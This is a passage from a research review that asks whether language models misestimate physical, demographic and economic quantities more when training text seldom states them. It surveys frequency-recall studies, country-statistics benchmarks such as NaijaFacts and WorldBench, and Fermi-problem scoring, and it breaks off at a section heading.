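Many crowdworkers also seem to have misread the question. For 353 tweets, they expected the author to leave within a day, while the models predicted a stay of over a month. Yu and colleagues accepted the models' answers for 266 of these because the crowdworkers had judged the stay at a particular place, such as a church, instead of in the city. Yu and colleagues discarded the other 87 tweets. About 70% of the final answers are "more than 30 days", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 0.58, well above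 the human result.

The tweets show that recent models can often infer a rough duration from clues, but not that they can do this for an implicit quantity. Deleting "5 days" from the tweets doesn't change the training text, and travel websites have plenty of information about how long people stay in places.

Text written before a model existed can't include how long that model takes to do a task. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), models from four families estimated their own durations for 68 tasks, and the estimates were 4 to 7 times too high (a log error of about 0.6 to 0.85). They predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds, probably because text gives durations for people doing similar tasks. This is a failure on a quantity that text rarely states, but it isn't a fair comparison with a familiar object like a kettle, which has appeared in ordinary prose for centuries.

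### Are some kinds of quantity harder?

Sakamoto and Aizawa distinguish facts with one correct number from facts with a typical range. A week has exactly 7 days, so a model can learn the 7 as it learns any other word. An adult man is about 170 cm tall, but 168 and 175 are also reasonable, so the model has to learn that these numerals stand for similar values. Sakamoto and Aizawa expected the fixed numbers to be easier for models.

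The older tests allow a rough check because each has a score for BERT after some training on the task. The last column below shows how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the ceiling BERT closed. The ceiling is human performance for NumerSense and MC-TACO, and the random-draw score for scalar probing.

| Quantity | Test | Baseline | BERT | Ceiling | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
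| Small counts | NumerSense | 8% | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| Lengths | Scalar probing | 24% | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Masses | Scalar probing | 15% | 33% | 54% | 47% |
| Prices | Scalar probing | 24% | 33% | 48% | 38% |
| Timing of events, including duration | MC-TACO | 17% | 40% | 76% | 38% |

Counts were not clearly easier for BERT than lengths or masses. The low result for the timing of events fits the hypothesis, since people seldom write down how long things take. But the result for prices is just as low, even though prices are very common on the web.

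Neither comparison is strong. Giving partial credit on MC-TACO raises its figure to 44%, and using a ceiling of 100% would cut all three scalar probing results to between 12% and 24%. NumerSense also used a larger version of BERT than scalar probing did.

### The quantities that never enter the test

DoQ contains only quantities that someone has written down, and most of its entries are rare. Of its 118 million combinations of a noun and a type of measurement, about 14% occurred more than five times and only 0.2% more than 1,000 times. Zhang and colleagues say the dataset covers more than 350,000 words, which matches the number of entries with over 1,000 occurrences. If they used only those entries, their test left out nearly everything that text rarely states.

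This could hide the effect completely. Suppose a model's average log error falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in the number of printed values for a quantity. Going from no printed values to 1,000 would then lower the error by 0.3, a factor of two. A test limited to quantities with 1,000 to 100,000 printed values would miss that drop and find one of only 0.2.

Each repetition of a number probably also helps a model less than the one before. A model that has processed the weight of a dog 1,000 times gains little from the next 1,000. If the improvement stops after a few hundred repetitions, the test would find no effect, because all the improvement would have occurred at lower counts than the test covers. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that printing a number makes no difference.

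A second problem is that DoQ's values are sometimes wrong because they share the text's biases. Elazar and colleagues give the example of alfalfa. Web pages mostly give the weight of a harvest, in tons, although a single plant weighs grams. A test based on DoQ would accept the harvest figures and count the weight of a plant as wrong by a factor of around a million. Temperatures show the same bias, since people write about heatwaves more than about ordinary days. For example, DoQ puts Turkey's average temperature at 58.8°C.

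The scores for kettles would probably be wrong too, because the typical mass near the word might be the empty weight of about 1 kg. A model that correctly estimated the weight of a full kettle at 2.7 kg would get a log error of 0.43, while a model that copied the empty weight would get a perfect score. The test would then reward models for repeating text in the cases where text is a poor guide.

Elazar and colleagues argue that DoQ is fairly resistant to reporting bias because it draws on so many web pages. They have some evidence, as DoQ identified the larger of two objects in up to 87.7% of pairs in an existing dataset. But a comparison can be right even when both values are wrong. If web pages exaggerated the weights of lions and wolves by the same factor, DoQ would still correctly rank lions as heavier.

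NumerSense and MC-TACO avoid this problem because their answers come from people. But every core sentence in NumerSense comes from a public collection that states the number, and a model may have trained on that collection. General tests of common sense can't replace these tests. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models and found that scores on four popular general tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of eight related tasks. The scores predicted performance on TimeDial, which tests reasoning about time, on some measures but not others.

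The cleanest solution is to measure the objects. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) does this for size, with 10,813 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?" The answers come from three-dimensional scans of the scene or, for 331 questions, a tape measure, so they don't depend on published figures. However, each question comes with a photograph, so a wrong answer may be a failure of vision. Work on weight has also turned to images, and *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) cites errors of around 80–100% for earlier systems that estimated mass by reconstructing an object's shape. There appears to be no similar test of recent models with measured weights and text-only questions, though one could be made with a few hundred household objects and a kitchen scale.

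## Are models more accurate on what training text repeats more often?

Language models recall a fact more accurately when their training text repeats it more often. Several research groups have found this since 2022, mostly for facts whose answer is a name, such as a poet's birthplace. It is much less clear whether repetition also improves estimates of quantities.

In a typical study, researchers take a model whose training text is public, count how often something occurs in that text, group the test questions by the count, and compare the model's accuracy across the groups. The result depends heavily on what they count. For the height of the Eiffel Tower, 330 metres, they could count mentions of the tower, occurrences of the numeral 330 anywhere (including prices and page numbers), or passages that contain both. Only the third count comes close to V, the number of times text states the value,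 and it could still include a passage about a hotel near the tower that charges 330 euros. The hypothesis concerns what happens when V changes and T, the number of mentions of the thing, stays the same.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models are better at arithmetic with common numbers. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, and tested three models trained on it. The largest was GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters. Two of the 11 tasks were addition and multiplication. Two more replaced the operator with the symbol #, so the model had to infer the operation from examples. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as minutes to seconds. Each prompt contained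 up to 16 solved examples.

The researchers then subtracted accuracy on the 10% of items with the rarest terms from accuracy on the 10% with the most common ones. For arithmetic, the table below uses the frequency of the first number in the question. For conversions, it uses how often the number occurs within five words of the unit.

| Task for GPT-J-6B | Solved examples | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
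|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 82.7 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole gap for multiplication. The test multiplied about 100 first numbers by each number from 1 to 50, so the most common 10% is only about ten numbers. These are probably small or round ones like 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer, and GPT-J-6B still scored more than 20 points higher with 24, the more common number. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim.

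The study also covers only common numbers, since even the "rare" ones occur millions of times in the Pile. More importantly, it counts how often the numbers given in the question occur. A model asked for 24 times 18 is given both numbers and needs a procedure for multiplying them, while a model asked for the weight of a full kettle has to produce the number itself.

Razeghi and colleagues came closer to this second case when they counted how often a question's terms occur near the correct answer. With this measure, the gap grew from 77.6 to 89.9 points for multiplication but shrank from 82.7 to 48.5 for converting minutes to seconds. So it isn't clear that seeing the question and answer together matters more than seeing the question's terms alone.

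Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. The original questions would probably show little now, because the gap has to disappear once a model gets nearly everything right, as GPT-J-6B already did with decades. Harder number tasks leave more room for an effect. Ni reports that GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer to 76.6% of the standard problems in one benchmark of number skills, but to 40.2% of those outside the standard range. Nobody seems to have checked whether the errors involve rarer numbers.

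*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tests whether embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, are more accurate on common numbers. It infers how common a number is from the length of its vector, since common tokens tend to have shorter ones, and compares the more common half of the numbers with the rarer half. It concludes from the comparison that adding more numbers to the training text is unlikely to help much.

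How precisely a model represents each number may matter more than how often training text repeats it. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered numerical values almost perfectly from the vectors that language models use for numbers. The small remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

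### Counting the subject and the answer together

For facts about people and places, the most useful measure of repetition is how many passages contain both the subject and the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted such documents in the training data for a set of quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Among questions with fewer than five, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy, and neither did the number mentioning the answer.

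People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted more carefully by marking mentions of people, places and organisations throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones like "the team". They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. The number of passages containing both the subject of a question and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number of mentions of either one, and better than page views. If this also holds for quantities, a study that measures only how famous a thing is will miss much of what determines a model's accuracy.

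Recall of a fact can correlate very strongly with how often it appears in training text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The probability of recall had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the number of documents containing both subject and answer. But that probability is an average over many facts, and individual facts are harder to predict. For English, the best simple rule was to predict recall whenever at least 108 documents contained both. This was right for 82% of the facts, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so predicting recall for every fact would have been right almost as often.

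The model also recalled some facts that were rare in languages such as Catalan, mostly because English text stated them often. So even when a fact is rare in one kind of text, the model may have learned it from another.

### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check the 8,913 references the models returned. Each reference was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication and whether it fitted the topic. Smith co-founded the checking service, but human reviewers agreed with it in 94% of their ratings.

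The formula is:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's parameter count in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's predictions for the topics with the most and fewest works.

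| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as choosing a topic with over 1,600 times as many works. Across the 16 models used to fit the formula, size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

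The effect of S is hard to interpret because the models chose which references to give. For climate change, a model can list the ten papers it remembers best out of more than a million, but for rural dropout prevention, ten references are nearly a third of all the papers in the catalogue on that topic. Models would therefore do worse on narrow topics even if they were equally likely to remember any given paper. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes how often text repeats a fact with how many facts there are. A model asked for the weight of a kettle can't choose which fact to give, and they say that their formula remains untested on numerical quantities.

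One of the examples does involve a number, the publication year. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The model had learned the title but apparently not the year.

### Famous names and forgotten years

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared names with founding years for things such as universities, museums and bridges. This is the closest available evidence on the hypothesis, because it compares two kinds of fact about similarly prominent things. Li measured prominence by how many Wikipedia language editions had a page on each one.

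| Wikipedia editions | Names recalled | Years recalled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but only a small fraction say when it opened. A bridge's fame would then help a model learn its name much more than its opening year, as the hypothesis predicts.

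However, Li didn't count how often the years appear in text, and the most prominent group has only 39 cases. A year may also be harder to get exactly right than a name. An answer of 1936 instead of 1937 counts as wrong, though its log error is only about −0.0002. Populations would be a better test than years, because some countries have thousands of times as many people as others.

Comparing years only with other years avoids some of these problems. Models' recall of founding years was 20 points higher for journals than the journals' prominence predicted, and 31 points lower for towns and other places. Li again attributes the difference to repetition, because a town's founding date usually appears in a single "History" section, while citations constantly include journal names and years.

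But the names show the same pattern. Models recalled journal names 22 points more often than predicted. For universities, names and years were both about 12 points above the prediction, and for museums, names were 12 points below it and years 10 points below. This suggests that models know more about journals in general, not just their founding years. Citations also give the year an article was published, which is rarely the year the journal was founded.

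Numbers may be harder to recall even when text states them. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that models from 2023 did worse on dates and numbers than on names. Every answer in the test appeared on the subject's Wikipedia page, so the dates and numbers were all stated explicitly. A test that compared recall of well-known names with estimates of how much things weigh, where text doesn't state the weight, would therefore exaggerate the effect of leaving a value out of the text.

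*Head-to-Tail* (2023) provides some evidence against the hypothesis. Models did worse on obscure subjects, but they were about as accurate on uncommon attributes as on common ones. If text states uncommon attributes less often, the hypothesis predicts a clear drop in accuracy on them. However, an attribute's popularity is only a rough guide to how often text gives its value.

### Does repetition cause the accuracy?

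Facts that training text repeats frequently also tend to be simpler than rare ones, have more connections to other facts, and appear in more varied wording. Any of these differences could help a model, so researchers have to change the training text to separate their effects from the effect of repetition.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this by deleting training text. They chose a set of quiz questions, removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of at least one question (about 30% of the training text), and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many such documents. Other mentions of the subjects remained, so this is good evidence that stating the answer matters. But the answers were mostly names rather than numbers, and the deletions also made the subjects appear less often.

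Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of repetitions. They wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people, each with six facts including a birth date, and mixed them into web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, and this number did not depend on what the biography contained. Models with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as repetitions increased from roughly 10 to 100.

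Recall also depended on the training method. Models trained with 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use to reduce computation, needed about 1.5 times as many repetitions to reach the same recall on web text, though their general prediction error was only about 2% higher. Two models can therefore seem almost equally good overall but differ in how well they recall rarely stated facts.

Lu and Zhang's experiment can't test the hypothesis directly, because each biography stated all six facts. A person's birth date therefore appeared exactly as often as the person did, so T and V rose together.

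For *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers also trained small models on text without numbers or arithmetic symbols, and others on the same amount of ordinary text. The models trained without numbers were worse at predicting arithmetic problems. However, the study was about whether models could work out how to use zero, not how well they estimate quantities.

No published study seems to relate the log error of a model's estimates to how often the true value appears in training text. The recall studies can't show this relationship because they mostly score a near miss the same as any other wrong answer. A wrong answer also may not mean that the model never learned the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models can fail to produce a fact when the request takes an unfamiliar form.

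Researchers could look for the relationship in existing models by counting how often public training text states the weights of a few hundred objects. If the training text is secret but the model is open, they may be able to estimate such counts from the model's internal states. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a method for estimating how often training text mentions pairs like John Lennon and the Beatles. The method was fitted on one model and worked about as well on another.

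A small change to Lu and Zhang's experiment would give stronger evidence. Each invented person could have a body weight and appear in 64 biographies, with the weight stated in anywhere from none to all of them. T would then be the same for everyone while V varied. Lu and Zhang ran all their training on a single consumer graphics card, so the experiment would need little compute.

The weights would have to follow some pattern, though, because a model could only memorise random ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument about such arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Text gives clues to a kettle's weight, so the invented weights should depend on details in every biography, such as height and build. A model could then estimate a weight it had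 never seen, and the experiment would measure how much worse that estimate is than one for a weight stated 64 times.

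## Do models know the figures of places they know well in prose?

A country can appear often in text even though most of its statistics rarely do. News reports about Nigeria, for example, cover elections, football and oil, but seldom give the percentage of households that have a refrigerator. Places therefore offer something close to a natural experiment on the hypothesis, because how often their figures appear in text varies without researchers arranging it. Researchers can also check a model's answers against official statistics instead of taking their own measurements.

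### The same questions about three countries

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 questions about Nigeria and matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions, mostly about population and health. The models answered every question in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. If a model had learned a fact but couldn't handle Yorùbá, for example, it would do worse in Yorùbá than in English.

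| Subject of the question | Asked in English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

The country affected scores more than the language did. In English, the average score was about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the UK and US, while switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the average on Nigerian questions by 9 points. The three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored 66–79% on the UK and US questions, but the highest score on Nigerian questions in any language was 31%. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the averages by less than two points.

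Afolabi and colleagues' test can't establish their conclusion that the models mostly lack the Nigerian facts altogether. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models often store facts that they fail to produce when asked directly. Leading models in that study failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. The *NaijaFacts* prompt told models to give only the answer, so they may have stored some of the facts they failed to produce.

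Claude Opus 5 answered 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It got 95.8% of the culture questions and 97.7% of the politics questions right, but only 26.0% of the statistics questions. All three scores are for the same countries, so general ignorance of Africa can't easily explain the low score on statistics.

However, the culture and politics questions cover facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, which are among the most repeated about any country. Scores so close to 100% can't show whether a model knows Africa as well as Europe. *ListQA* (2026) used harder questions, whose answers are lists of facts, and found that models did worst on African and Asian subjects. Models therefore seem to know less about Africa in words as well as in numbers.

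### Figures in tables

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the problem is the format in which the statistics are published. Every figure in their test is public, but it appears in a table inside a PDF report. Training text is mostly running prose, so a public figure can still hardly appear in it. If they are right, letting models look up official tables should help more than training them on more ordinary text.

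This explanation is close to the hypothesis, but it combines two possible causes. Developers may leave the PDFs out of the pretraining corpus, in which case the text rarely states the figures. Or the corpus may include the tables, and models may learn less from a table than from a sentence. *NaijaFacts* tests neither, since nobody counted the figures in any corpus. British and American statistics also come in tables, so the explanation works only if journalists and websites repeat those figures in prose more often than Nigerian ones.

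*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), an older test, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. The World Bank publishes these in the same format for nearly every country. Error was the difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two. It averaged 0.32 for Europe and Central Asia and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa.

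The format of the World Bank's tables can't explain that difference. Models sometimes cited the World Bank, which suggests that they were trained on its data, but answers that cited it still had an average error of 0.465. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data matters but leave the cause open. Neither a country's population nor its total economic output was closely related to the error.

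When a Cohere model could search the web, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap in error between rich and poor countries nearly disappeared, falling from 0.15 to 0.02. The figures for poor countries were therefore available online in a form that a model could use, as we would expect if Afolabi and colleagues' explanation is right.

A similar pattern appears in estimates of public opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet use, though each factor explained at most about a quarter of the variation between countries.

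### How much of the gap comes from the test?

*NaijaFacts* counts a near miss as wrong, as Li's test of founding years did. A language model judges the answers, accepting rounding such as 89% for 88.9% but not a clearly different figure. If a survey finds that women have 4.8 children on average and a model answers 5.0, the log error is only 0.02, but the judge would probably mark the answer wrong. A right-or-wrong score of 26% therefore doesn't show whether the other answers were off by 5% or by a factor of ten.

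Official sources can also give different figures, as the World Bank and national surveys do for fertility rates. Afolabi and colleagues chose one source for each statistic, so a model that had learned the other official figure could be marked wrong. They have released the models' answers, so anyone could calculate the log errors.

The WorldBench results suggest that the difference between regions might look much smaller on a log scale. For a single answer, errors of 0.32 and 0.46 mean being wrong by factors of about 1.5 and 1.9, or log errors of 0.17 and 0.27. The difference is real, but too small to suggest that models know the statistics of countries in one region and know nothing about those in the other.

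Models did worse on Nigeria than on the UK. Strict grading can't explain the gap, because the same rules applied to both countries. But the comparison doesn't hold familiarity fixed, since there is presumably more English text about the UK than about Nigeria. T and V therefore both change with the country.

Afolabi and colleagues reply that online prominence can't be the cause, because text mentions the US far more than the UK and models scored almost equally on both. This compares only two countries, and it may reveal more about the effect of how often text mentions a country than of how often it states the country's figures. Newspapers and official websites could state British and American birth rates about equally often even if they mention America more. If so, the similar scores would support the hypothesis, since the number of mentions differed and accuracy barely did.

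Some answers may also be easier to guess for rich countries. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US answers come from an international programme that monitors water and sanitation. Nearly everyone in these countries has clean water and a toilet, so a model could often guess a figure near 100% without having learned it. Such guesses could account for at most eight or nine points of the 30-point gap. Some of the UK and US questions also differ from the originals, because the researchers substituted a comparable question when the original would have been unnatural there.

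The biggest weakness is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one report, the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024. Models averaged 8.6% on these questions. Eleven other questions are about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for, and have answers in words. Models averaged 59.8% on those, which made up about 43% of all the correct answers about Nigeria. On the 89 questions with numerical answers, the average across languages was only about 10%.

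That makes the result for numbers look worse, but also less general. A model whose training corpus lacks this one report would miss most of the test. The report came out in 2025, and two of the eight models are adapted from Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Afolabi and colleagues argue that recency isn't the problem, because models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, but there are only three such questions.

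### Different statistics for the same places

Researchers can hold a model's familiarity with places fixed by comparing its errors on several statistics for the same places. In WorldBench, any model's lowest error on population was 3.6%, while the lowest average error across all 11 statistics was 19%. A country's population probably appears in text far more often than, for example, its spending on education as a share of the economy.

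Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found a sharper contrast for US counties. In *Revealing economic facts*, they had Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, its answers clustered on a few values, as if it were giving many counties the same rough guess.

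This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison between Nigeria and Britain, because the model had seen each county's name equally often for both statistics. It still isn't conclusive, because populations are easier to rank. They differ by factors of thousands, so a model can rank counties fairly well from a vague sense of which ones are big, whereas rates of overdue mortgages all lie within a few percentage points. Exact recall of a population is harder to explain this way. Buckmann and colleagues also found that a simple model fitted to Llama's internal states ranked counties better on the uncommon statistics than Llama's written answers did, so the clustered answers understate what Llama had learned.

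*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models, some with web search, on narrative questions about local events and culture in US counties and on numerical questions about the same counties. The best scores were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, achieved by two different systems with web search. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both, at 52.5% and 12.8%.

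Again, the grading was stricter for numbers. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the true value, a log error of less than 0.01. For narrative answers, a language model judged whether the meaning was right, with instructions to ignore minor differences in wording and consider partial credit for mostly correct answers. Gao and colleagues also report how often answers matched the answer key exactly. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's narrative score without search falls from 52.5% to 28.0%, still more than twice its numerical score. Lenient grading probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

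The numerical questions also cover statistics that few people would write about, such as the percentage of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised and the change in permits for apartment buildings between 2021 and 2022. At least seven of the 34 statistics give the number of businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. The Census Bureau's tables give counts of these businesses, so Gao and colleagues seem to have calculated the rates themselves, and there may be no text that states them.

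The narrative answers came from local news stories and Reddit discussions, so someone had already written about each of them in prose. LocalBench therefore compares facts that people write about with figures that appear mostly in tables, which is roughly the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. But the subjects also differ, since a narrative question may be about a town festival and a numerical one about fertiliser. Gao and colleagues attribute the low numerical scores to the models' design rather than a lack of training data, though they didn't measure how often the figures appear in text.

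### Does a rough idea survive?

A model may be able to estimate a quantity well even if it has never learned the published figure. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Census tracts are the neighbourhood-sized areas that the US Census Bureau uses for its statistics. Each prompt gave the tract's location and land area.

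None of the tract estimates exactly matched any of four published figures, but the typical errors were only 15.0% and 16.7% (log errors of about 0.06 or 0.07). Most of the estimates would have counted as wrong under the rules of *NaijaFacts* or LocalBench.

The models didn't need to know much about each neighbourhood to be this accurate. Giving every tract the typical population of a Cook County tract would produce an error of 33.5%. A statistical formula that also used land area and was fitted to the county's other tracts had an error of 15.0%, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's. The models had no such data to fit, so they must have learned roughly how many people live in a tract. In Brown and Siegler's terms, they had the metric knowledge, and the prompt supplied much of the mapping knowledge.

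The answers also looked like estimates rather than recalled figures. Across block groups, the smaller areas that make up the tracts, a tenfold difference in true population became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in Grok 4.7's. This magnitude compression is a sensible response to uncertainty, since an estimator with little information about an area should guess close to the typical value.

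In a larger follow-up, Shah and colleagues used 60 tracts that each consist of a single block group, so both names refer to the same place. GPT-6.1 Sol's population estimates were typically 17% lower when the prompt called the area a block group than when it called it a tract. A model that had memorized the published number would have given the same answer both times. GPT-6.1 Sol was consistent for Cook County as a whole, giving its exact 2020 population in every run.

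Models can also rank places without giving their actual figures. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on locations around the world. The models received each location's coordinates, address and a list of nearby places, then rated it from 0.0 to 9.9 on measures such as infant mortality. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with actual infant mortality and 0.76 with population density (1 is a perfect ordering). Averaging the model's likely digits, instead of taking its single most likely answer, raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.84.

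Infant mortality is the kind of health statistic that *NaijaFacts* tests, so models can estimate roughly where a place ranks while failing to give its official figure. But the locations were spread across the world, and a model that only distinguished rich countries from poor ones would get much of the order right, so a high correlation doesn't show that a model could rank the states of Nigeria.

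The models' ratings were also wrong in the other direction. They consistently ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, even though, according to Manvi and colleagues, the models could state the populations of these areas when asked. A printed figure evidently didn't guarantee that models had a good sense of the quantity. However, the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one rates a single small location and the other gives the population of a whole region.

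### The right number for the wrong state

Sometimes a model gives a real figure that belongs to another place. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) looked for this error in models' answers about the income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The limits are percentages of the federal poverty level and vary by state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol twice for each of three limits in all 50 states and Washington, D.C.

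The models were right in 48–68% of their answers about pregnant women and infants, but in 21–28% of those about parents. For 25 of the 153 limits, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times, and Claude did so for 10. For example, for New Mexico's infant limit, GPT gave New York's figure of 405%.

A wrong answer that equals another state's limit doesn't prove that the model confused the two states. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so such matches will often occur by chance. If Feng had counted every match, the totals would have been 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. Many of those numbers were older limits from the right state, or the same limit under another reporting rule. For example, Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma equals Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018.

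Feng also checked whether a model that knew one state's limit tended to give it as a wrong answer for other states, and found no significant effect. Only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared, so the check could easily have missed an effect.

Outdated figures were the most common repeated error for parents, accounting for 12 of Claude's answers and 13 of GPT's. A model that gives an old limit has learned a number that did appear in text for that state, and its log error is tiny if the limit has barely changed.

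## Can models work out a quantity from its parts?

A model may be able to calculate a figure it has never learned, such as the weight of a full kettle. Fermi problems test this ability. One example is estimating how much water a school uses in a week. Hardly any text states this figure for an ordinary school, but it can be estimated by multiplying the number of pupils by the water each one uses in a day and by the number of days.

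If models are good at working out a quantity from its parts, they should have little trouble with a quantity that text rarely states as a number, provided that text often gives numbers for the parts. Under the hypothesis, they should do worse when one of the parts is also rarely stated as a number.

Multiplying two estimates adds their log errors, and dividing one by the other subtracts the second log error from the first. If a model guesses twice the true number of pupils (a log error of 0.30) and a quarter of the true water use per pupil (−0.60), its answer for total water use is half the true value (−0.30). Errors can partly cancel in this way, but one bad estimate can also spoil an answer when the model knows all the other quantities well.

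### Scoring an estimate

In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced realFP, a set of 928 Fermi problems from web pages, quizzes and science contests. Each problem comes with a reference answer, the facts behind it and a short program that combines them. For the school, the facts are 516 pupils, 18 litres per pupil per day and 7 days, which gives 65,016 litres.

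Someone who imagined a school of 1,000 pupils would get 126,000 litres, and that is just as reasonable. The scoring therefore gives partial credit:

score = max(0, 1 − |log error| ÷ 3)

The answer of 126,000 is 1.94 times the reference answer, so its log error is 0.29 and its score is 1 − 0.29/3 = 0.90. An answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0.

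Models from 2021 did badly. Google's T5, after training on similar problems, scored 0.21 when it answered directly, slightly less than the 0.22 earned by answering "1,000" to every question. The best result, 0.32, came from a regression model, a small network that outputs a single value instead of writing digits.

A model's score doesn't reliably show how well it reasoned. To estimate the number of people airborne over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "around 10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, was close to the reference answer of 85,090. To estimate how many jelly beans fill a bucket, T5 correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. But its estimate of the bucket's volume was 134 times too small and its estimate of the bean's was four times too big, so it answered 10 instead of about 5,600.

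Kalyan and colleagues also had T5 write programs, which a computer then ran. When T5 supplied the facts itself, the programs scored only 0.04, far worse than its direct answers. When the prompt supplied the correct facts, they scored 0.36, so wrong facts evidently caused much of the error. However, the prompt contained only the relevant facts, so it also showed T5 which ones to use. Even then, 0.36 is a poor score for a model that has every number it needs.

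### A 2026 model on the same problems

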